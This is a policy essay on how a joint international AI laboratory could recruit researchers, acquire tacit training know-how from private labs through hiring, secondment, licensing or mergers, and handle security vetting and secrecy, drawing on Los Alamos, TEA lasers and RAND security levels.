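If Amodei's worry is justified, a joint laboratory may find it harder to recruit on mission alone as it grows. Anthropic had a famous mission and a strong network among safety researchers, yet it began to doubt its recruits' motives as it grew toward 5,000 staff. It offered high pay throughout, however, so it would have attracted people who wanted money whatever its size. Nobody knows how many strictly mission-driven researchers exist, but a laboratory of 2,000 or 3,000 people should not count on filling every post with them.

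There is better evidence that many researchers care about more than pay. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, October 2026) describes how leading scientists were using their scarcity as leverage over their employers. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had backed a petition on "pacing the frontier". OpenAI staff said they had helped push the company from resisting regulation toward supporting some of it, and its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that researchers had criticized. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns.

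A joint laboratory could recruit from these people. The petition alone has several times more signatories than the 150 or so people David Luan would trust with a giant compute budget, although the two groups may barely overlap. But most of the dissenters have chosen to argue from inside their companies, perhaps because they think they have more influence there or are unwilling to give up their shares. Either reason would also keep them from leaving for a treaty body, unless it was clearly about to become the place where governments decided how AI develops.

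The rebellion also suggests that such people may be difficult to employ. Curi reports that their perks include broad freedom to criticize company strategy and rivals on social media. Even OpenAI has limits, and it fired three employees that month for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Member states would probably tolerate less. A laboratory that hired researchers for their moral convictions and then forbade them to speak would invite conflict with them, particularly if its members wanted to use a model in ways the staff opposed.

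### Working for several governments instead of one

Forethought expects international ownership to attract foreign researchers as well as reluctant Americans. Foreign researchers might grow uneasy about helping to build AGI if the United States would end up wholly dominant. Both groups would have less to fear if several countries shared control.

Forethought offers no survey or hiring data for this, and the evidence is mixed. According to Curi, researchers complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon in 2026, so objections to military use by a single government can affect what a company does. But AISI also belongs to a single government, and Irving counts that among his reasons for joining. People seem to care which government it is and what it wants the technology for.

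A skeptical recruit would read the plan's details. The United States would hold a majority of the votes and could settle most questions alone, but deploying a model would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding members. Each founder's leadership could shut down the data centers with a kill switch. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. These checks are stronger than those a purely American project would have, and they might persuade a Canadian or a German. A researcher from China or India would have less reason to feel reassured, because neither country is a founder.

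Forethought compares its project mainly with a national one. A researcher deciding whether to leave OpenAI is instead choosing between a company and a group of governments, and may see the governments as the greater danger. International sponsorship is therefore a good reason to prefer a joint project to a national one, but a weaker reason to leave a private lab.

### Refusal and fatigue

Some of the most safety-minded researchers would refuse to build these systems for anyone. On the day of Anthropic's listing, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI autonomously builds more powerful AI. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". People who think this about the lab that talks most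 about safety may not feel better about one owned by governments.

How many researchers would refuse to join depends on the laboratory's purpose. MAGIC would stop if it could not prove its designs safe, so a researcher who wants a slower pace could join it without much discomfort. Forethought's project, by contrast, would run larger training runs than the companies otherwise would and would eventually build superintelligence. A laboratory meant to compete would find it hardest to persuade people, because it has to promise its funders that it will keep up and its most cautious recruits that it will not rush. It could hire those recruits for testing and oversight and others for training, but then its mission would do little to solve its shortage of people who can train frontier models.

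Motivation may also fade after people join. In a study by Deserranno that Ashraf and colleagues cite, health promoters at a nongovernmental organization who learned they would earn less than expected were 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. People who join for the work could react similarly if the work disappoints them. A researcher who expected to shape the future of AI but waits months for a committee to approve an experiment, and has no right to publish the result, has lost most of what made up for the salary. The scientists at Los Alamos put up with secrecy and isolation, but they were working during a war.

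Belief in the mission can lead people who study catastrophic risks all day to burn out, even when nobody obstructs their work. *“우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”* (이원지, 2026), an article in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, relays a Financial Times report that several AISI employees had taken leave because of mental strain.

More encouragingly, Irving found that bureaucratic friction at AISI fell over time, because each success persuaded officials to give the institute more freedom. The laboratory could also plan for turnover and offer posts of two or three years, which more people would accept than a whole career. Short posts suit specialists who come to work on a particular problem, but they are riskier for the teams that train models, which lose tacit knowledge with each departure.

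Some of the researchers who can now afford a lower salary probably also have a strong sense of duty. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, complains that the company's IPO has enriched many people who are effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement. But these people can afford to found a nonprofit or fund other people's research, so to recruit them, the laboratory would have to be a better use of their time.

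In the model from the Zambian trial, a ban on private frontier work would lower V, the value of the best alternative, for everyone whose skills are mainly useful for training frontier models. More of the most able people would then apply, including many who care little about the mission and just want to keep doing the work. An exclusive laboratory could fill its posts more easily, but it could no longer treat willingness to join as a sign of good motives. It would have to screen applicants for motive, and Anthropic's experience suggests that interviews are unreliable for this.

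## Moving staff and unwritten know-how out of private labs

A joint laboratory that fills all its posts still has to know how to train a frontier model. Some of that knowledge is explicit, which means people can write it down in papers, manuals or code. The rest is tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* compares tacit knowledge to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain. If the most important know-how is tacit, governments can't get it by buying documents. They would have to move the people who have it or pay for their work where they are.

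### Lasers and bombs

In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins began interviewing staff at seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defense laboratory had announced the device eighteen months earlier. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, reported that nobody he spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a group with a working laser, or taken on someone from such a group. Collins traced twelve such transfers, four of which involved people moving for a long period.

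Often nobody had thought the missing detail worth mentioning. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins recalls laser builders who worked from a circuit diagram and naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench. That made the wire to the top electrode too long, and the laser would not work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode. Another group could not machine its electrodes as precisely as its source had implied was necessary, while an American laboratory successfully used lengths of aluminum banister rail. Someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

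A TEA laser cost at most a few thousand pounds, so nuclear weapons are a closer match for the scale of frontier AI. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems of the atomic bomb. Less than three years later, his laboratory at Los Alamos had about 3,000 technical staff, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet scientists set out to copy it and still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. But they also had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so missing know-how explains only part of the delay.

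America's second weapons laboratory, Livermore, is a cleaner case because its designers had all of Los Alamos's written knowledge and worked in the same country. Their first two tests still failed. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis attributes this partly to their inexperience and partly to their wish to try new materials and techniques. He concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons program, but will make it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. A joint AI laboratory that starts without experienced staff would probably have the same problems.

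MacKenzie and Spinardi also conclude that a society can partly "uninvent" a technology if the people who practice it retire without training successors. This matters for plans like *A Narrow Path*, which would impose two decades of prohibition before the joint work on powerful AI begins. By then, the people who train today's frontier models would be out of practice or retired.

### What a training team knows

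Researchers in China call the know-how behind a model its "recipe", 华尔街见闻 reports. It covers the size of the model, the proportions of different data, the order of the training stages and various tricks. A team may train a model for weeks before learning that it used too much of one kind of text, and a single full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan (several million dollars) or more. Published reports describe the recipe that worked and usually leave out most of those that failed, so a newcomer without a record of the failures has to pay to repeat them.

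Keeping a large cluster running is a skill of its own. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, its engineers counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Dead chips and cables are the obvious faults. Faults that leave the run going but slowly spoil the model are worse, and an engineer who has seen the pattern before will recognize it sooner.

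A headhunter told 华尔街见闻 that only about 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining run, the first and longest stage of training. David Luan's figure is close, at fewer than 150, though both are guesses. A single recruit can bring a lot of know-how. Zhou Chang, who had led work at Alibaba on models that handle images as well as text, moved to ByteDance in 2024 and quickly helped it make a breakthrough in that area. Cheng Yean, a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5, joined Moonshot in 2026 and worked mainly on training its K3 model in coding, which was Zhipu's strength. Some candidates reveal their team's methods in job interviews.

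Know-how in AI is also easier to write down than know-how in laser-building, because the product is software and a well-run lab logs the settings and results of every experiment. A recruit with access to those logs could look up much of what a physicist in 1971 had to remember. Know-how also gets built into tools over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that once depended on a technician with "golden hands" and is now done by a machine that laboratories buy. Coding models are starting to do the same for AI research, since they can write training software and search logs for the cause of a crash. A joint laboratory could subscribe to them too.

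Nobody has measured how much of a lab's know-how is still only in people's heads, but Anthropic's rapid growth offers a hint. The data firm People in AI, cited by 宁, estimated in August 2026 that nearly three quarters of Anthropic's researchers had joined within the previous year. Their median time at the company was 0.8 years, although they had worked in the field for 12 to 16 years on average. These are rough figures based on LinkedIn profiles. Still, a lab in which most researchers are new can evidently stay at the frontier if they are experienced and the lab already has a core team, working code and good records. A joint laboratory built from scratch could hire experienced people, but it would start without that team, code or records.

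MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with American bomb designers are a reason not to rely on software alone. The designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines but insisted that these did not replace human judgment. A prediction within 25 percent of a bomb's actual power counted as "pretty good".

### How quickly latecomers have caught up

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and other leading groups. It had raised about $12 billion by the end of 2024 and put 100,000 chips into service in Memphis in 122 days. Its Grok 3 model came close to the best models in February 2025, and that July Grok 4 briefly led the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. xAI took about two years to catch up, with ample money and an owner who could approve anything immediately.

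Moonshot, a Beijing company also founded in March 2023, took longer and had fewer chips. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, writes that Moonshot's July 2026 model, Kimi K3, cut the lag of the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) from more than a year to about four months. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index in October. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

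How Moonshot did it is in dispute. American labs accuse Chinese ones of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Moonshot says that K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture and training method. 佘 regards K3.1 Pro as evidence for this, because it improved after the American companies had tightened their defenses. That evidence is suggestive at best, since Moonshot could have collected outputs earlier. The answer matters a good deal for a joint laboratory, because the leading companies' terms of use forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. A law-abiding public body could therefore distill those companies' models only with their permission.

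Meta had money, chips and a long record in AI when it set up its superintelligence laboratory in mid-2025. It paid about $14.9 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI, whose founder became its chief AI officer, and made the very large offers described earlier. People in AI estimates that Meta hired 778 research scientists in the year to August 2026 and lost 785. The recruitment drive was the most expensive in the industry, but so far it has not put Meta in the lead. More than a year after the hiring began, by Willison's account, neither Meta nor xAI had a model that scored above Moonshot's. That comparison uses a single index, which is a narrow test, and Meta may still do better.

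Thinking Machines started with people rather than chips. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025 with several former colleagues and raised about $2 billion within months. Its first product, released that October, was a tool for customizing other organizations' open-weight models. Within a year of its founding, three co-founders had left for Meta or OpenAI.

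These cases suggest that a new laboratory needs at least two years to reach the frontier, and more than three if chips are scarce. Those estimates are probably optimistic for a treaty body, because all four companies could offer shares and decide quickly, and because looking only at well-known latecomers leaves out the start-ups that gave up.

### Starting from a published model

A joint laboratory could start by downloading the best open-weight model on its first day. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far such models lag by looking up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind by December 3. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. A government that refused to build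 on a Chinese model would therefore start about three months further back.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of general capability. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that in October the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Raschka's figures also leave out unreleased models.

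So a laboratory could open less than a year behind, at almost no cost. But unless Moonshot or someone else keeps publishing models, the lag grows by a day every day until the laboratory trains a better model itself. Closed labs may also be gaining an advantage that a new laboratory couldn't download. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they may now be training models directly on user feedback, and a new laboratory would have few users.

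### Hiring and borrowing people

To train its own models, the laboratory could hire researchers one at a time. California, where many of them work, does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. British courts enforce reasonable ones, and Google DeepMind has reportedly used them to stop some departing staff from joining rivals for up to a year. Trade-secret law applies in both places. Researchers may take their general skill to a new employer but not code, documents or confidential results. It is hard to say whether knowing that a particular data mixture doesn't work counts as general skill or as a confidential result. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking its secrets to a new job at OpenAI.

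Treaty organizations usually have immunity from national courts, so a company that believed a former employee had shared its secrets with the laboratory might sue the employee instead, and few people would join at that risk. The founding states could solve this by passing laws that let former employees share what they know with the laboratory, but the states would then have to compensate the companies or face a long fight in court.

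Hiring people individually also breaks up teams. MacKenzie writes that the first atomic bombs were the work of "a complex, differentiated organization", in which each person knew only a narrow part of the project. Someone who tuned the data mixture at OpenAI may not know how its engineers kept the cluster running.

Borrowing a whole team on secondment keeps those parts together, and because the company consents, it has no reason to sue. The contract would have to settle who owns any improvements and what the team may tell its employer when it returns. The team might still teach its hosts little. The British university laboratories Collins studied cooperated little, mainly because they saw one another as competitors, although nearly everyone Collins interviewed said at first that their laboratory was open to visitors. Some answered every question but volunteered nothing, and one scientist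 said he had told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Visitors who don't know what to ask learn little this way.

The most helpful laboratory in Collins's study was a government one so far ahead that it had little to fear from the others. By that logic, companies would help a competing laboratory least when it was about to catch up with them. An exclusive laboratory could expect more openness, since the companies would no longer have a frontier business to protect. But even people who are willing to teach lose time for their own work. One of the laser's inventors told Collins that requests for lectures and appearances had stopped his development work for a year.

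### Licensing and merging

Under a license, the laboratory would get a company's weights, its training code or both. The weights would give it a working model from the first day, so they would be far more useful than Fuchs's description of a bomb. But the laboratory would need the company's know-how to build the next model. The code would show which settings the company chose but seldom why, and much of it would be written for the company's own chips, data and internal tools. The company might also have no right to share some of its training data, because publishers license it on terms that exclude other users.

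In a license-and-hire deal, a technology company pays a start-up for the use of its technology and separately employs its founders and best researchers. To get Inflection's team, Microsoft paid $620 million for a license and $30 million for a waiver of legal claims. Google paid $2.7 billion for a license from Character.AI and rehired its two founders. By one count, there have been at least six such deals since 2024, worth more than $40 billion in total, including Nvidia's $20 billion agreement with the chip designer Groq.

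A joint laboratory could use one such deal to get a core team, working code and a promise not to sue. The legal position is uncertain. None of the six deals went through the full American merger review, and the Federal Trade Commission announced in January 2026 that it would examine the practice. The company left behind also tends to suffer. Character.AI's parent, for example, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Staff at a frontier lab would know this and remember Inflection's nearly worthless options, so they would probably bargain for better terms.

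Governments could go further and merge entire companies into the laboratory. This would bring over everything the companies have, including their logs, their junior staff and the people who know how to find the logs. But the governments would have to buy out the shareholders, at more than $1 trillion for Anthropic alone, or expropriate them and pay compensation. Google DeepMind has no separate shares to buy, because it is part of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Competition authorities would normally object to a merger of the leading labs, so the members would need to pass a law exempting it.

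Owning the company does not oblige its researchers to stay, and combining rival teams takes time even under one owner. Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023 and released their first joint Gemini model that December. Google has not led consistently since. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described Gemini 4 Argon, from October 2026, as the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. Managers are also tempted to cut duplicate teams after a merger. But ByteDance keeps two comparable teams in some core areas so that if a rival hires one away, the other can carry on.

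### Leaving the know-how where it is

Under Forethought's contracting plan, the know-how would not have to move. Researchers would keep their colleagues, code and shares, so in principle work could continue the day after signing. Forethought expects the unusually large training runs to attract companies to the project. Its draft treaty would also let very large companies buy a stake, though only countries could vote. A contractor with a stake would profit from the project's success as well as from its fee.

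The main legal task is to write a contract that settles who owns the new weights, whether the company may use what it learns in its own products, and what happens to methods it had already developed. A listed company's directors also answer to shareholders, who may object if the best model belongs to someone else.

The laboratory's staff would lose the chance to learn by training models themselves. They would only read reports about training runs, and would struggle to tell a real technical obstacle from an excuse. Replacing the contractor would also be slow. The laboratory could demand copies of all code and logs, but Livermore had the equivalent from Los Alamos and still failed at first. Forethought's option of using several companies would help if each trained models itself. Placing the laboratory's own researchers in the contractor's teams for a year or more would also help, since similar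 long stays moved know-how between laser laboratories.

CERN has turned to a company for this kind of expertise. On October 15, 2026, CERN and the French AI developer Mistral announced a statement of intent to build a "Large Physics Model". They plan to train it on billions of simulated proton collisions so that it could identify particles, flag unexpected signals and do other work that now takes a chain of specialized programs. CERN contributes its physicists, data and experience of large-scale computing, while Mistral contributes its experience of training large models.

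CERN has used machine learning for years and stores about an exabyte (a million terabytes) of collision data, yet it still went to a company. This suggests that skill in training large models is difficult or slow to build in-house, even for the institution that most proposals use as their template. CERN may also have wanted to support a European company. The agreement is only a statement of intent, for a model much narrower than frontier models, and the partners have announced no budget or deadline.

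CERN also had a strong bargaining position because companies could not get data from the Large Hadron Collider anywhere else. An AI laboratory that competed with OpenAI and Anthropic would have little to offer them except money and help with chips and power, while one with exclusive rights to frontier work could offer them the only legal way to continue it.

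## Security vetting and secrecy

A joint laboratory with the people and know-how to train a frontier model must also keep others from stealing the model and the methods. Governments usually do this by vetting candidates, which delays hiring, and by limiting what each employee may learn, which slows the research.

### What a thief would gain

Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), according to estimates in *Securing AI Model Weights* by RAND (2024), an American research institute. Someone who stole the weights would pay only the running cost, and the owner could no longer restrict or monitor how they used the model.

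The theft of a model from a competing laboratory would do limited damage. The best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones, so the stolen model would soon lose most of its value. A theft from an exclusive laboratory would do more harm, because the thief would get what the treaty forbids everyone else to build, and no lawful open-weight model would be close behind.

Training methods are worth stealing too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on model weights to know-how. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. At that rate, a spy who obtained a year's worth of unpublished methods could train an equally capable model with about a third of the compute. Someone can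 give away a method in one conversation, whereas weights can fill terabytes, so a security team has some chance of noticing when they are copied.

A spy might work for a member state, because a government that feared the project would collapse, or that the United States would take it over, might want its own copy of the weights. Forethought proposes splitting the encrypted weights among the founders, which guards against such theft but doesn't stop a member's intelligence service from recruiting a researcher who knows the methods.

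RAND defines five security levels (SL) by the type of attacker each should stop. The last column of the table gives example requirements, including measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added to protect know-how.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's rough resources | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, encrypted disks |
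| SL2 | Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Restricted central storage of weights, monitoring of staff behavior |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Isolated networks, two people present for the most sensitive access |
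| SL5 | Most capable states, top priority | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Government-style vetting, no remote work, separate staff for each top secret |

Juijn and colleagues would keep most of their laboratory's research at SL1 or SL2, protect its most capable models at SL3 or SL4, and occasionally test the integrity of staff. They expect the laboratory might need SL5 later. Forethought's draft treaty is stricter and calls for models that nobody can steal, even with a state-level cyberattack. That corresponds to SL5, which RAND cautiously defines as a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

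### How vetting works and how long it takes

Britain's security checks build on one another, as the Institute for Government's *Government security vetting* explains. Every civil servant undergoes checks of identity, criminal record and right to work. For a Security Check, which allows regular access to secret material, officials also look at the candidate's finances and at the records of MI5, the domestic intelligence service. Developed Vetting, for regular access to top-secret material, adds a full review of the candidate's finances, a long interview about matters such as relationships and drug use, and interviews with people who know the candidate. There is no fixed pass mark, so an assessor weighs all the evidence. A candidate who fails loses the job offer but can appeal.

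In the American process, the candidate submits forms and fingerprints, investigators check records and interview people, and officials then decide whether to grant the clearance, a step called adjudication. According to ClearanceJobs, a trade site citing official figures, a first Top Secret clearance for a defense contractor's employee took an average of 243 days in mid-2026: 20 for the forms, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication. A Secret clearance took 197 days. Adjudication accounts for more than half of the wait for Top Secret, so hiring more officials to make these decisions could shorten it.

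The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives a shorter official average of 148 days for high-risk posts across the government in early 2026. But that figure leaves out the slowest tenth of cases and covers government employees as well as contractors. The US audit office, GAO, has found the official data on clearance times not reliable enough, so all these numbers are approximate.

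Britain publishes less about its vetting times. In April 2022 its vetting agency completed only 7 percent of Developed Vetting cases within the 95-day target, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). That September it completed 15 percent of Security Checks within their 25-day target. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025), a minister told Parliament that the agency was now meeting all its targets. In the Cabinet Office's *Defence* (2026), the same minister was asked for the longest waits and declined to give detailed figures on security grounds. The Institute for Government says Developed Vetting can still take more than six months.

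The British recovery shows that a government can clear a backlog within about two years. Priority treatment also helps. Australia's vetting agency, AGSVA (2026), reports that its highest clearance took a median of 184 days over the past year, but 84 days for priority cases. A joint laboratory could reasonably ask for such treatment, because its hundred or so cases a month would add little to the more than 120,000 investigations pending in the United States.

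### Eight hundred people waiting

If 100 people a month accept jobs at the laboratory and vetting takes eight months, nobody starts work for the first eight months. After that, 100 people start each month and another 100 join the line, so 800 are always waiting. In general, the number waiting equals the number of people who accept jobs each month multiplied by the wait in months.

If nobody drops out, vetting delays every start by eight months but doesn't reduce the number of people who start each month. A laboratory with 100 starters a month would reach 2,000 staff after 28 months instead of 20. The delay is much more harmful if people drop out while they wait. If 5 percent of those waiting took another job or changed their minds each month, a third would be gone before their clearance arrived. The laboratory would then need about 150 people to accept offers each month to get 100 starters,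 and the number waiting for clearance would grow to roughly 1,000.

Candidates may well drop out during vetting. The Performance Accountability Council writes that many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of it. A researcher who stays at a private lab while waiting continues to vest shares, and the employer has eight months to make a better offer. The laboratory could pay candidates while they wait, but paying 800 people $1.5 million a year each would cost $1.2 billion a year.

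American agencies avoid much of the wait with a preliminary determination, a quick review that lets someone start work while the investigation continues. This review takes 24 days on average for high-risk posts. About 80 percent of the people undergoing vetting don't have to wait for the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). That share is based on partial data and includes many less sensitive jobs, so it may be too high for a frontier laboratory. The table compares the result of using this share with two other remedies.

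| Arrangement, at 100 starters a month | Waiting to start | At work without full clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone waits eight months | 800 | 0 |
| Priority cases take four months | 400 | 0 |
| 80 percent start after 24 days | About 220 | About 580 |
| Vetting comes before the offer | Almost none | 0 |

Under the third arrangement, the laboratory would need useful work for about 580 people still waiting for security clearance. Juijn and colleagues' plan has work for them in its lower tier, which would include open safety research and practical uses of the models. A laboratory that kept everything secret would have little for them to do. They could do little to train the main model until their clearances arrived.

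If the laboratory vetted candidates before making offers, they could wait while still employed elsewhere. It would need more investigations, because some of the people who passed would turn the job down. If half did, the laboratory would need to complete 200 investigations a month and would have 1,600 people under investigation at any time. Candidates' employers might find out, because investigators talk to colleagues. The founders could also start vetting likely recruits while their parliaments were still ratifying the treaty, so that most of the initial eight-month delay overlapped with ratification.

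Researchers at a contracted or absorbed company already know the secrets, so barring them from work for eight months while they were vetted would halt projects and protect very little. Governments would probably have to vet them while they worked and decide what to do about those who failed.

### Many passports

The laboratory would recruit from an unusually international profession. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers accepted at a leading AI conference and estimated that about 42 percent of top researchers worked outside their home country in 2022, down from 55 percent in 2019. These figures are approximate because MacroPolo used the country of a person's first degree as a stand-in for country of birth. Among top researchers at American institutions, slightly more came from China than from the United States.

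National vetting systems suit people who have lived in one country. The United States normally gives clearances only to its own citizens. Britain reserves few posts for its nationals, but the government's guide *Vetting explained* says vetting officers may ask about a candidate's nationality and connections overseas, particularly in countries with which Britain has difficult relations. For Developed Vetting, officers usually also expect about ten years' residence in Britain, because they can't easily check what a candidate did elsewhere.

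NATO and the EU deal with this through mutual recognition, in which each member vets its own citizens to a common minimum standard and the others accept the result. A joint laboratory could do the same. Forethought chose the five English-speaking founders partly because they already share secrets through the Five Eyes arrangement, but the other four founders are outside it.

If members accept each other's security clearances, the laboratory is only as secure as its least careful member. When British scientists joined the atomic bomb project, its American head, General Leslie Groves, accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted them. One of them was Klaus Fuchs, who was already spying for the Soviet Union. Members would also have to worry that another member's security service had cleared its own spies.

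The founding governments might insist on checking one another's candidates. If each of nine founders could reject anyone, and each independently rejected 2 percent of candidates, together they would reject about 17 percent. Each case would also take as long as the slowest government's check, and a government could use its veto in unrelated disputes. A safer design would let every member submit information but leave the decision to one office, with a deadline.

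An intergovernmental laboratory would have to decide which country vouches for dual nationals. If either country can, candidates may choose the more lenient one, but requiring both will usually make dual nationals wait longer than people with one passport. Researchers from countries outside the treaty are even harder to vet, since no member would rely on the Chinese government to certify a Chinese citizen.

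Both problems would be easier to solve if the laboratory went by residence instead of nationality, so that the country where someone had lived for the past ten years did the vetting. Juijn and colleagues cite an estimate that 55 percent of top AI talent is in the United States or Britain, so those two countries could do much of the work. The United States would have to relax its citizenship rule, though, and recent arrivals would still not qualify.

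### What secrecy does to research

Once staff are cleared, secrecy rules determine how they work. The main rule is need-to-know, under which the laboratory divides its secrets into compartments and each person sees only those their job requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this the central principle for protecting know-how. They think SL1 and SL2 would burden staff very little, and that the burden of SL3 would be noticeable but manageable for a company.

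At SL4, researchers would work on isolated networks in buildings without wireless internet. They could work remotely only from approved places, and would have to report certain relationships and submit planned publications for review. Guards would screen researchers as they left. At SL5, nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and some staff might have to live on site. The rules would allow no exceptions, even if a system failed during critical work.

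These restrictions would interfere with how a training team learns. Someone who works on data may notice an error that a reinforcement learning colleague has been trying to explain for a month, but only if they're allowed to talk. Compartments also block the long visits and casual conversations through which tacit knowledge spreads. On an isolated network, engineers can't download software updates directly, so somebody has to inspect each one and carry it in.

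SL4 also rules out AI coding assistants that run on someone else's computers. A laboratory with its own frontier model could run it on its own secure computers and lose little, but a new laboratory without such a model would have to use an open-weight one several months behind the best. Meanwhile, its rivals would be using their latest models to write code and analyze experiments. Security would therefore slow the laboratory most while it was trying to catch up.

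Nobody seems to have measured how much such rules slow a frontier lab. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts who agreed that the costs of SL4 and SL5 were high but disagreed about whether the two levels were worth the disruption. Only one of the 20 workshop participants attended as an expert in AI research, so the people who would work under the rules had little say.

The economist Daniel Gross studied the secrecy orders that the US government imposed on more than 11,000 patent applications during the Second World War. He found that the orders largely kept the inventions out of public view but also held back later inventions that would have built on them. Affected companies shifted their patenting to other fields. These findings are relevant to a laboratory meant to spread knowledge among its members, because they show what outsiders lose when inventors can't publish. They provide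 little evidence about how secrecy affects the speed of work inside a laboratory.

### Groves and Los Alamos

Evidence from inside secret laboratories comes mostly from recollections of the atomic bomb project. Groves thought each scientist should know only what the job required. He argued that this made the work faster as well as more secure, because it made people "stick to their knitting". Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, thought the scientists had to understand one another's problems, so he held a weekly colloquium where scientific staff could hear about the whole project. Groves disliked the colloquium but let it continue, while strictly limiting what Los Alamos could share with other sites. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, had resigned within weeks of arriving, largely over Groves's security rules.

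The physicist Richard Feynman described how secrecy slowed a group of young soldiers who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos. Nobody had told them what the numbers were for, and they solved three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to explain the project to them, they solved nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate. The explanation doesn't account for the whole gain, because they also reorganized the work, but Feynman recalled that they came up with many of the improvements themselves once they knew the purpose.

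Secrecy also created a danger at Oak Ridge, the plant in Tennessee that enriched the uranium. Workers didn't know what the material could do, so they were storing too much of it close together and risked an accidental chain reaction. Feynman had to explain the physics to the plant's staff before they could store it safely. An AI laboratory could make a similar mistake if the team testing a model for dangerous behavior was not allowed to know how another team had trained it.

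Groves also had reason to want strict compartments. Besides Fuchs, another physicist at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall, passed important information to the Soviet Union. Stricter compartments might have limited what Hall learned, but they would have limited Fuchs less, because he worked directly on the design of the plutonium bomb. This supports using Oppenheimer's compromise at a joint laboratory, with strong outer security and a few large compartments inside. The laboratory would then depend heavily on its vetting, because one spy inside could learn a great deal.

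### Private labs are tightening too

The laboratory's disadvantage would be smaller if its competitors adopted similar rules, and they have begun to. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved some of its technology onto offline computers, put fingerprint scanners on certain rooms and allowed staff to discuss some projects only with colleagues on an approved list. Anthropic began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, and security was one reason it gave for delaying a training run in late 2026. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said some developers still kept weights on researchers' laptops, but expected labs to confine them to data centers.

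Competition limits how much security companies will adopt on their own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think organizations could reach SL3 while remaining recognizable companies, but that SL4 and SL5 might require government help. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to bring American AI systems to SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of detailed rules for AI data centers, argues that such standards should be designed to preserve productivity. If Washington required SL5 of private labs, their staff would face much the same restrictions as the joint laboratory's, and the joint laboratory's remaining disadvantage would come mainly from having to vet people of many nationalities.

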